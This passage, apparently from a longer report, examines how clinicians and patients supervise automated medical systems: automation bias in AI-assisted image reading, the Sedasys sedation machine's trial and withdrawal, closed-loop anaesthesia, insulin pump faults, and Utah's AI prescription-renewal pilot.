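The easiest remedy is to have the clinician record her own reading before she sees the machine's. Pesapane recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) as protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It should bring *d* in the earlier formula close to zero, but it can't help with cancers that are hard for both the clinician and the machine.

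Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Reading first thus makes clinicians more independent but not necessarily more accurate. It is most useful when the hospital keeps both answers and sends disagreements to someone else. If clinicians can quietly delete their own findings after seeing that the machine didn't mark them, much of the benefit may be lost. Recalling every patient flagged by either the clinician or the machine protects against this but produces many false alarms. Reading first also takes longer, so a hospital that bought the machine to save time may not want to do it.

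It seems promising to show clinicians how sure the machine is. Dratsch proposed displaying the probability of each output, according to Medical Xpress (2023). In the best test so far, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

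The rating was the average judgment of three other language models, so the researchers had in effect added a second machine to check the first. Other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may be much worse at recognising one that ChatGPT makes naturally, since they could easily make it too. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure.

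A confidence score does little to help clinicians notice a finding that the machine never marked. The software that Taib and colleagues tested marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100, and a maker could lower that threshold so that fewer cancers went unmarked. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took 34 seconds over a case with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for one with none. More marks would mean longer reading times and more false alarms to dismiss, and perhaps less attention to each mark.

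Explanations of a model's output have had mixed results. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with the heat map and 11.3 points without it, a difference well within chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%.

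By contrast, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and found that heat maps cut automation bias from 36.1% to about 17% of the cases where the AI was made to give a wrong answer. Six readers at one hospital is a small sample next to 457 clinicians, but the tasks also differed. A heat map over normal tissue on a mammogram reveals the AI's error, whereas a map over the lungs on a chest X-ray with several plausible diagnoses looks reasonable whichever one the model has chosen. Pesapane warns that such a map can make a wrong answer more convincing.

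Training did not prevent the problem in the one trial that Sánchez found, by Qazi and colleagues. The physicians had all spent 20 hours learning about AI, and bad advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether they would have done even worse without the course. General lessons about AI may also be the wrong kind of training. The second readers who dismissed so many of the machine's false alarms had spent 30 minutes on ten practice cases and a page about that product's weaknesses. The study didn't test whether this training helped, but it takes so little time that a hospital might reasonably provide it anyway.

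A hospital can directly measure how often clinicians catch a diagnostic machine's errors only by planting known errors in their ordinary workload. Counting how often clinicians overrule the machine is not a substitute because, as Sánchez points out, a rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking or that the machine is nearly always right.

The planted cases should include both missed disease and false findings, because a reader can be good at catching one and poor at catching the other. They also need to be numerous, because finding 30 out of 50 would fit a true catch rate anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Someone has to keep planted results out of real patients' records, and readers should know that the scheme exists but not which cases are planted. Knowing this may keep them alert, since any image without a mark could be a test. None of the trials described here tried that, so a hospital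 that starts planting cases should compare its readers' performance on them in the first and sixth months to see whether the effect lasts.

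## Setting supervision for sedation and anaesthesia machines

Hospitals and regulators usually have to choose a supervision level before anyone has measured how many of a machine's errors the staff catch. The FDA faced this choice with Sedasys, a machine that gave propofol to patients during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies. Its maker, the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon, wanted gastroenterologists and nurses to use it without an anaesthetist. The FDA approved it in 2013 with restrictions, and Ethicon withdrew it in 2016.

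### How Sedasys controlled the dose

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how staff controlled the dose with Sedasys. A nurse or doctor entered a starting dose rate of at most 75 micrograms of propofol per kilogram of body weight per minute. Sedasys used this rate and the patient's weight to calculate a loading dose, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the entered rate. If the patient was still too awake, staff could raise the rate, but they had to wait three minutes between increases, which gave them time to see the effect of each one.

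Sedasys also limited dose increases based on a test of responsiveness. The patient held a handset that vibrated while the machine gave an audible prompt, and had to press a button in reply. A moderately sedated patient can still do this, so one who stops replying may be slipping into deep sedation, in which breathing often weakens. If a patient was deaf or couldn't press the button, a clinician checked responsiveness instead.

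The machine wouldn't give propofol without an oxygen supply, and it adjusted both the oxygen and the drug as the patient's readings changed.

| Reading | Automatic response | Left to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 96% | Raised the oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute | Nothing yet |
| Early (yellow) alarm: saturation down to 92%, or slowing breathing | Suspended propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered | Check the patient |
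| Later (red) alarm: saturation down to 85%, or apnoea | Stopped propofol | Treat the patient, then restart the drug by hand |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm only | Decide whether to stop the drug |

Sedasys didn't react to low blood pressure because the cause might be a faint, which less propofol wouldn't necessarily help.

Sedasys was a closed loop in one direction only, because it could cut or stop the drug by itself but only a person could increase the rate. A slipped sensor that makes the patient seem awake can lead to an overdose with the fully closed-loop pump described earlier, whereas with Sedasys it could at worst stop the machine from correcting a dose that staff had chosen.

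Staff could bypass most of the limits. If the patient was briefly in pain, they could press a button for an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram. A 70-kilogram patient would receive 17.5 milligrams in about 14 seconds, as much as the machine would otherwise give in five minutes at 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Sedasys blocked an extra dose only if less than 90 seconds had passed since the last one. During an alarm for low oxygen or apnoea, it displayed a warning but still gave the dose when someone pressed the button.

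This design is defensible because a clinician may know that the alarm is false or that the patient is about to move with a camera in the bowel, but it made the patient's safety depend on the judgment of the person at the button. In the main trial, staff used the button to give at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of all the propofol. Egan, an anaesthesiologist who received consulting fees from Ethicon, describes the dosing in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* as "by infusion only (no boluses)", which the trial figures contradict.

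### The 1,000-patient trial

In 2007, eight American centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedation, which was midazolam with an opioid painkiller. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, and no anaesthesiologist had to be present. The FDA allowed this on the basis of two earlier studies with 96 patients, in which an anaesthesiologist was present at every procedure.

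The main measure combined how far oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. For example, a patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 100 second-percent.

| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual sedation | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Mean oxygen shortfall (second-percent) | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
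| Saturation below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Apnoea for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in oxygen shortfall was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). A few patients had a large effect on these averages. The worst-affected colonoscopy patient in the usual-sedation group scored 7,040, which added 19 to that group's average, more than the entire Sedasys average. The FDA therefore repeated the analysis without the extreme cases, and the colonoscopy result became stronger. The result also held without the two centres that had the worst scores in both groups.

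Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, so Sedasys evidently did little to prevent apnoea. Much of its advantage may have come from extra oxygen. The trial required at least 2 litres a minute for everyone, but only Sedasys automatically raised the flow as saturation fell. If that explains the result, a hospital could get some of the benefit by giving more oxygen during ordinary sedation and using a capnograph to detect apnoeas that a pulse oximeter would miss because of the extra oxygen.

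The FDA was worried because 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended at least once, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) under usual sedation. Some didn't react even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), and the average time in deep sedation was about the same in both groups. Egan stresses that none of these episodes led to breathing or circulation problems in the Sedasys group. Most were brief, although one colonoscopy patient was too deeply sedated for 16 minutes.

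None of the 496 Sedasys patients had a serious adverse event, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. The trial also left out people with a body mass index of 35 or more or with diagnosed sleep apnoea, whose airways are more likely to close under sedation. It compared Sedasys with midazolam rather than with propofol given by an anaesthetist, so it did not test whether the machine and a nurse are as safe as an anaesthetist.

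### Why the FDA required two layers of supervision

In 2009 an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in favour of approving Sedasys with conditions. The FDA refused approval, and Ethicon appealed. FDAnews' *J&J’s Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012) reports that the two sides settled the appeal about three months before the FDA issued a more favourable letter.

The refusal concerned who would give the drug. Propofol's label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, and the FDA thought the episodes of deep sedation were a reason not to widen that group. Ethicon had proposed training nurses and gastroenterologists to rescue deeply sedated patients, but nobody had tested whether patients did well in the care of people with that training.

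The final restrictions required one person in the room to manage the sedation and do nothing else. All ten panel members had supported this. The gastroenterologist is watching the bowel on a screen, and a nurse who also passes instruments will be looking away from the patient at the busiest moments. The person managing sedation also had to complete training in propofol's effects, capnography and managing a blocked airway. The programme that Ethicon submitted combined online lessons with five simulated emergencies.

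The second layer was an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist, who had to be immediately available. The FDA defined this as being on site to respond to an emergency, but did not specify a response time. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anaesthesiologists' committee that reviewed Sedasys, told Gapinski (2016) that it wasn't clear whether the person had to be in the room, a few minutes away or just somewhere in the institution.

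The dedicated person can lift a patient's jaw within seconds, which is all most patients who stop breathing under light sedation need. If that doesn't work, the anaesthesia professional has the skill to put in a breathing tube. The FDA ordered two studies to help decide whether this second layer of supervision should be permanent.

### The case for an anaesthetist, and the case against

The American Society of Anesthesiologists said it was dangerous to replace human expertise with a machine, according to MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016). The society dropped its opposition when Johnson & Johnson agreed to limit its Sedasys machine to procedures such as colonoscopy.

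The medical argument for this position is good. People vary in their response to propofol, so a dose that makes one patient drowsy can put another under general anaesthesia. Anyone who gives the drug must therefore be able to rescue a patient who becomes more deeply sedated than intended. Midazolam and opioids have antidotes, but propofol has none, so someone has to keep the patient breathing until it wears off. Anaesthetists manage airways every day, whereas an endoscopy nurse might go months without ventilating a patient with a mask. The FDA wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether simulator training could replace an anaesthetist's practical experience.

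Gastroenterologists answer that most of this already applied to their usual practice. Nurses were giving midazolam and opioids without an anaesthetist, and in the trial's colonoscopies, three times as many of those patients had low oxygen as patients sedated with Sedasys. Requiring an anaesthetist on site only for the option with the better oxygen results seems inconsistent. Sedasys also came with closer monitoring and, according to the FDA, more sedation training than gastroenterology teams typically receive.

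They also valued the drug itself. Otto Lin, a gastroenterologist at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, the first American hospital to use Sedasys, said it let his team use propofol "without having the added cost of having anesthesiologists administer [the drug]" (Becker's ASC, *Virginia Mason Medical Center gastroenterologists use Sedasys system for propofol delivery*). In a study there, patients sedated with Sedasys spent almost 20% less time in the recovery room than patients given midazolam and fentanyl (Medical Xpress, *Computer-assisted sedation reduces patient recovery time by almost 20 percent*, 2015). Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System* also emphasised quick, clear-headed recovery.

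Both sides had money at stake. Gapinski reports that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential American market at 15 million procedures. Even at $600 each, anaesthesia for all of them would cost $9 billion.

The gastroenterologists have better evidence on common problems, because the trial was large enough to measure them. The anaesthesiologists' argument is about rare problems, which the trial was too small to rule out. These would be harder to treat after propofol than after midazolam, because propofol has no antidote. That seems a good enough reason to start with an anaesthesia professional on site, but a much weaker reason to put one in every room, since the trial's patients did well without one.

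Some hospitals let gastroenterology teams give propofol without a machine like Sedasys. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* describes this arrangement in a single-centre study of 454 procedures to remove growths from the bowel lining. While the endoscopist worked, a second physician and a nurse gave the propofol and watched the patient, with continuous capnography. The hospital's chief of anaesthesiology oversaw the training, but the training required no minimum number of supervised cases. This is closer supervision than the FDA required in the room for Sedasys, which is reasonable because the procedure is longer and more complex.

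### Why Ethicon withdrew Sedasys

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the Sedasys business to concentrate on products with more growth, and denied that safety was a factor. An insider told the *Wall Street Journal* that interest had never met expectations. Johnson & Johnson was cutting jobs and restructuring its device business at the time, so a product with slow sales was vulnerable even if the hospitals that had it were happy with it.

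The way American insurers paid for colonoscopies may have hurt Sedasys the most. Gapinski explains that the clinic typically received one payment for the whole procedure, including sedation equipment and drugs, while an anaesthesia provider billed separately. If a clinic brought in an anaesthetist, the insurer paid up to $2,000 more and the clinic lost nothing. If it used Sedasys, the insurer saved that money, but the clinic had to pay $150 to $200 for supplies out of its fixed payment and buy the machine for up to $200,000.

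Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who qualified. After seeing the added cost and longer set-up, it reserved the machine for patients who were hard to sedate with the usual drugs.

The FDA's restrictions probably reduced sales too. Carl Noback, who worked for an anaesthesia services company, told Gapinski that many colonoscopy patients were too ill to qualify, since the approval covered only people who were healthy or had mild disease. Small clinics without an anaesthesia professional on site couldn't use Sedasys, and large hospitals had less need of it because they already had anaesthetists.

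Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) gives the anaesthesiologists' campaign as one reason for the slow uptake. MIT Technology Review says it isn't clear how much the hostility mattered, but that it probably didn't help. The society had dropped its formal opposition by the time the machine was withdrawn, and Apfelbaum said he was disappointed by the machine's withdrawal. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer, thought fear of lawsuits had put hospitals off.

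Sedasys was also recalled after Ethicon found in May 2015 that some users had degraded the control unit's plastic by disinfecting it in ways the instructions didn't specify. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, according to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' database. The problem was unrelated to how Sedasys chose a dose, but fixing it would have added to the cost of a product that was already selling badly.

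None of this is evidence that the supervision rules were too strict or too lax for patients' safety. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) reports on 2,677 patients who had colonoscopies with Sedasys at Virginia Mason. The hospital eventually used it for more than 8,000 procedures. Andrew Ross, the hospital's head of gastroenterology, said Ethicon told him the decision was "driven purely by economics".

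### Closed-loop general anaesthesia

General anaesthesia is more demanding than sedation because the patient is unconscious and often can't breathe unaided. Many anaesthetists already use target-controlled infusion, in which they choose a drug concentration and software calculates the pump rate from the patient's age, weight and other features. This is an open loop because the software predicts the concentration without measuring the patient's response. In *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, Billard (2015) counted lower workload for the same quality of control among the best-established benefits of target-controlled infusion.

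Closed-loop systems usually measure the response with the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the patient's brain waves. Someone fully awake scores near 100, and the usual range for surgery is 40 to 60.

Closed-loop systems generally keep patients closer to the target depth of anaesthesia than people do. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) randomised 180 surgical patients at three Chinese hospitals. Closed-loop control did better than open-loop control on a score that combines typical distance from the target, fluctuation and the share of time in range. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial of 119 children aged one to six, the closed-loop group spent more of the operation at an adequate depth and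 less of it too lightly anaesthetised.

There is less evidence that patients fare better as a result. *Robotic Anesthesia*, a review, describes a trial of 44 heart-surgery patients in which the closed-loop group had fewer episodes of low blood pressure. This is encouraging, but it was measured during the operation. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* followed patients for two hours after burn surgery. Its controller adjusted an opioid using an index of the body's response to pain, derived from small variations in heart rate. The 26 patients in the automatic group had an abnormal heart rate or blood pressure for 4.2% of their time under anaesthetic, compared with 19.4% under manual control, and they received less of the opioid. Afterwards, the two groups had similar pain and needed similar amounts of painkiller.

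### Closed-loop blood-pressure control

The results for blood pressure are similar but clearer. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials totalling 215 patients. Patients on closed-loop control spent about 34 percentage points more of the time within the target range and 18 points less with low blood pressure. The size of the benefit varied a lot between trials, partly because they tested different controllers with different targets.

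Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no significant difference in complications or time spent in intensive care. They estimated a 27% reduction in major complications, but the data were consistent with anything from an 85% reduction to more than three times as many. Most of the trials followed blood pressure for only a few hours.

These trials were far too small to settle the question. If 10% of patients normally suffer kidney injury after major surgery and better pressure control cut this to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, roughly 30 times as many as in all six trials together. Better control could therefore prevent a worthwhile number of injuries without any of these trials showing it.

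It's hard to say how many hospitals routinely use closed-loop systems in 2026. Billard wrote in 2015 that open-loop target-controlled pumps were in clinical use almost everywhere except North America. But Gairola, Solanki and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, describe automated anaesthesia as still in its early stages. Felippe and colleagues list closed-loop vasopressor systems for operating theatres, intensive care and childbirth, but also report technical weaknesses that limit their use. Hospitals may not be able to buy a system tested in a published trial, since some, including the opioid controller, were custom-built for research.

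Other developers have left the dosing to people. *Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system* tested software that assists the team during sedation for endoscopy, and patients whose teams used it woke sooner and had fewer adverse events. Such software raises fewer questions about supervision because a person still gives the drug.

### Why better control doesn't mean the anaesthetist can leave

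The good results in the opioid trial came from a controller working alongside an anaesthetist, who put each patient to sleep, placed the breathing tube and adjusted the opioid through the software's manual mode. The team switched the controller to automatic only when surgery was about to begin, and the anaesthetist continued to manage the propofol. An engineer also stood by in case the software failed. The trial therefore compared an anaesthetist who had a controller with one who didn't. An anaesthetist who corrects a problem before it does harm makes the controller's safety record look better, so nobody can tell from that record what would have happened without her.

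The Sedasys trial measured control less precisely than these studies did, but it was run without an anaesthesiologist, so it provides more evidence about supervision than any trial in which one was present throughout.

Staying on target is only part of an anaesthetist's work. She also keeps the airway open, notices bleeding, treats allergic reactions and decides whether the target still suits the patient. If a patient is bleeding heavily, a controller can hold the bispectral index at 50 and raise the norepinephrine to keep the blood pressure at 70. Both numbers will look good for a while, although the patient needs blood and a surgeon to find the source of the bleeding.

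Stopping is also less safe for an anaesthetic pump than it was for Sedasys. If Sedasys stopped, a patient who was breathing for herself usually woke within minutes. A patient whose anaesthetic pump stops during an operation may wake while still paralysed by a muscle relaxant and unable to tell anyone.

A closed-loop system might still let hospitals use anaesthetists differently. In an American care team, the controller could make some of the dose changes that the nurse anaesthetist makes now, but the staffing studies described earlier don't justify having each physician supervise more rooms as a result.

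### Choosing a supervision level for a colonoscopy

Suppose a hospital is considering a successor to Sedasys with the same controls. Its endoscopy unit does 20 routine colonoscopies a day. A typical patient is 58 years old and of normal weight, with mild, well-controlled high blood pressure.

The hospital should first check whether the evidence applies to this patient. *Sedation in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* lists the main risk factors, including frailty, obesity, sleep apnoea, serious heart or lung disease, previous trouble with sedation, and a long or complex procedure. The patient has none of these and would have qualified for the Sedasys trial.

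At the trial's rates, about seven patients a day would stop breathing for more than 30 seconds, one would have low oxygen, and one every two days would become too deeply sedated. The physician in the room is busy with the camera, so the unit needs a nurse whose only job is to watch the patient and manage the sedation. Problems would be frequent enough to keep the nurse attentive and give her daily practice at lifting a chin. She would need regular drills in giving breaths with a mask, because she would do this much less often. The only patient recorded as needing it in the trial was in the usual-sedation group, so a unit with similar results could treat 500 patients, or five weeks' worth, without a single case.

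With the timings used earlier, an anaesthesia professional who is 90 seconds away needs 140 seconds to start helping a patient who has stopped breathing. If the nurse first tried to open the airway and called only when that failed, the professional would need about 165 seconds. With oxygen through nasal prongs, some patients have less than two minutes before their oxygen falls too low, so the nurse must be able to keep them breathing until help arrives. An anaesthesia professional on a video link could advise the nurse but couldn't put in a breathing tube.

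The remaining choice is whether to have the anaesthesia professional on site or in the room. A separate professional for each procedure would cost $600 per patient, or $600,000 per 1,000 patients. If the rate of serious harm without one in the room were 6 in 1,000, the highest rate consistent with the trial, and the professional prevented all of it, the hospital would pay $100,000 for each case prevented. Avoiding a death or brain injury could easily be worth that much. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, each case prevented would cost $6 million, and the hospital could probably protect more patients by spending the money elsewhere.

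For this patient, the hospital should choose a dedicated nurse in the room and an anaesthesia professional who is immediately available and free to leave any other patient. The unit should run an unannounced drill to time how long the anaesthesia professional takes to reach the room, and delay the next colonoscopy whenever she is unavailable. It should also forbid extra doses during an apnoea or low-oxygen alarm until someone has checked the patient's breathing, because the machine would only display a warning. If the next patient has sleep apnoea and a body mass index of 37, the trial does not apply, and the anaesthesia professional should be in the room from the start.

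## Setting supervision for insulin pumps and prescribing software used at home

At home, a person wearing an automated insulin pump is usually the only one close enough to correct its errors, which can occur while she is working, driving or sleeping. Her physician chooses the settings and checks the pump's records every few months, which counts as reviewing afterwards.

The patient has some advantages over a nurse. She knows what she has eaten and whether she is about to go for a run, and she may feel shaky or sweaty as her glucose falls. But perhaps a quarter of adults with type 1 diabetes have lost much of this early warning, and anyone can sleep through it. Low glucose also clouds thinking, so an insulin overdose can leave the patient unable to supervise the device just when she needs to.

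### How an automated pump chooses a dose

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose. Too much insulin can cause confusion, a seizure or death, and several hours with too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Stopping insulin delivery is therefore only a temporary fallback for a pump.

Control-IQ, an algorithm in insulin pumps made by Tandem, is a typical example. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes from the fluid between cells, where changes lag several minutes behind the blood. The algorithm uses recent readings and the insulin still active in the body to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. The pump raises its background insulin rate if the forecast is above 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and lowers it if the forecast is below about 112. If the forecast is below 70, the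 pump stops insulin until glucose recovers.

When the forecast passes 180, the pump can also give an extra dose of up to six units, at most once an hour. This dose is 60% of what the algorithm calculates the patient needs, which leaves some room for a wrong reading. If readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a background rate that the patient and her clinician programmed.

Most of these systems still need the patient to enter her meals. Injected insulin takes around an hour or more to reach its full effect, while bread or juice can raise glucose much faster. If she eats without entering the meal, the pump will respond only after her glucose has started to climb.

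The limits reduce the damage from a bad reading but don't remove it. Suppose a sensor reads double the true value, so a patient's glucose of 110 appears as 220. If one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50, the algorithm calculates that she needs 2.2 units to return to 110 and gives 60% of that, or 1.3 units. If nothing else changes, her real glucose falls by about 65, to 45, which is dangerously low. The sensor shows 90, so no alarm sounds. As with the badly placed blood-pressure transducer, the displayed value looks normal when the error has made the real one dangerous.

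### Time in range and severe lows

Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomised 168 people aged 14 or over to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. After six months, the Control-IQ group spent 71% of the time in range and the other group 59%, a difference of nearly three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe low, one that needs another person's help. One person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that delivers insulin failed.

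A severe low is by definition one the patient can't correct alone, so it is the best measure of whether patients can supervise these pumps. But severe lows are rare. The Control-IQ group had none in about 56 patient-years of use, which is still consistent with a true rate of around five per 100 patients a year.

Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the "bionic pancreas", a system that needs less input from users. They entered only whether a meal was usual, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. In 326 people over 13 weeks, time in range was 65% with the device and 54% with standard care. There were 17.7 severe lows per 100 patients a year with the device and 10.8 without it, but that difference comes from roughly ten events against three and could easily be chance.

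Systems that need no meal entry have had smaller trials. Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested one in 26 adults with type 1 diabetes whose glucose was initially poorly controlled. Their glucose was in range 50% of the time with the automatic system and 36% with an ordinary pump and sensor. Time with low glucose was about the same. In 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, a similar system raised time in range from 32% to 66%, with no severe lows.

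These results are good for people who often forget or misjudge their meal doses, though 50% is well short of the 71% that Control-IQ users reached in a different group of patients. A fully automatic system also changes the patient's job as supervisor. A patient who enters every meal looks at her pump several times a day and may notice something odd. If she no longer has to enter meals, she will probably look less often, and nobody has measured how many faults she would then miss.

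### Faults that patients can and can't catch

Manufacturers' recalls and safety notices show what the patient is up against.

| Device and year of notice | Fault | What the patient could notice | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 app for Android, 2023 | Dropped a decimal point typed as the first character, so ".5" became 5 units | The wrong dose on the screen before she confirmed it | Two adverse events |
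| Tandem's iPhone app, 2024 | Kept restarting and drained the pump's battery, which could stop insulin | A low-battery alarm, if awake to hear it | 224 injuries |
| Dexcom glucose receivers, 2025 | A faulty speaker could leave alarms silent | A vibration or a message on the screen | 56 injuries |
| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, 2025 | Some read falsely low for long periods | A finger-prick test that gave a higher result | 736 serious injuries and 7 deaths worldwide |

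A patient can quickly catch the decimal error because the app shows her the dose and waits. She can catch the drained battery if the alarm wakes her. The fault in Abbott's sensor is harder to catch because a falsely low reading looks like a real one. She may eat sugar she doesn't need or skip a dose, and a pump connected to the sensor would also hold back insulin, so following the display more carefully does her more harm. Only another measurement, such as a finger prick, would reveal the error, but many people wear a sensor so that they can stop pricking their fingers.

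Phones add other ways for alerts to fail. In February 2025 the FDA warned that people were missing alerts from diabetes apps after updating the phone's operating system, after connecting new headphones or a car speaker, or because a "do not disturb" setting had silenced them. It linked missed alerts to severely low blood sugar, severely high blood sugar and deaths. These changes may not produce an error message, so a patient who silences her phone for a film may not find out that she missed an alert until the next morning, if at all.

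The injury counts can help regulators decide what to investigate, but they are a poor guide to which fault is the most dangerous. They come largely from reports that patients, clinicians and companies send in, and the FDA warns that such reports can be incomplete, unverified or duplicated and don't establish cause. People with diabetes can have severe high or low blood sugar even when their devices work properly, and a sensor that someone has thrown away can't be tested. Reports also rise after publicity, while many people who treat a severe low at home never report it. Abbott's 736 injuries included 57 in the United States, where about 3 million of the affected sensors had been distributed, but these figures don't establish the risk per sensor or how many injuries the fault caused.

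A remote physician could not have prevented most of these injuries, since she would have seen the same false reading. The safeguards that suit these faults are a finger-prick test whenever the reading and the patient's symptoms disagree, an alarm that doesn't depend only on the patient's phone, and someone in the house who knows how to give glucagon. Many apps can also send the readings to a relative's phone. That helps if the patient sleeps through an alarm, but not if the sensor is wrong, because the relative receives the same number.

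Some patients can't supervise their own pump. A small child, a person with dementia, or someone who lives alone and no longer feels when their blood sugar is low needs someone else to do it. Refusing them a pump isn't obviously safer, since injections also depend on someone noticing low blood sugar, and insulin can't be stopped partway through the night once it has been injected.

### Software that adjusts insulin by conversation

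UpDoc, an American company, sells software for people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. Patients report their data by voice or chat, and the software tells them how to change their dose under a treatment plan that a clinician has specified. The FDA issued its clearance letter on 23 December 2025, and UpDoc announced the clearance the following June. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the company describes the product as the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model.

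Such a plan might add two units of long-acting insulin when the morning glucose has been above 130 for three days, and subtract four after any reading below 70. The clinician supervises the rule in advance, but not each dose. The software can't change the rule during a conversation, but it can apply the rule to a wrong number. If the patient says "one-fourteen" and the software records 140, it may add insulin she doesn't need. Reading the number back to her before changing the dose would catch most such errors, and because she injects the insulin herself, she has a chance to object.

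Nayak and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with a voice assistant in 32 adults with type 2 diabetes. Those who used it typically reached a suitable insulin dose in 15 days, while most of those in standard care still hadn't after eight weeks. The trial was too small to measure rare overdoses. But delay is also harmful, because a clinic that adjusts insulin every three months leaves many people's glucose too high in between.

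### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Patients are much weaker supervisors of software that renews prescriptions than of insulin pumps. A person with diabetes can check a glucose reading with a drop of blood, but she has no similar test for whether her kidneys can still clear a blood-pressure tablet. In January 2026, Utah nevertheless announced a programme that lets an AI system take part legally in renewal decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first such programme approved by a state.

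Doctronic is a New York company with an AI health chatbot and a telehealth service. The terms of the pilot are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for twelve months, so that the software could authorise renewals. (How federal law applies to such software is less settled.)

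A patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, for a more recent prescription. If the database shows a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the software asks what the drug is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests.

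The software can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. The software automatically escalates to a physician when the answers conflict, the case is complex, or symptoms suggest the medicine is causing trouble. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

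The original list of 192 medicines did not include insulin, but it included glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that can cause severe low blood sugar. The state has since removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

The agreement sets out three phases of decreasing physician review. In the first, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians check a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals.

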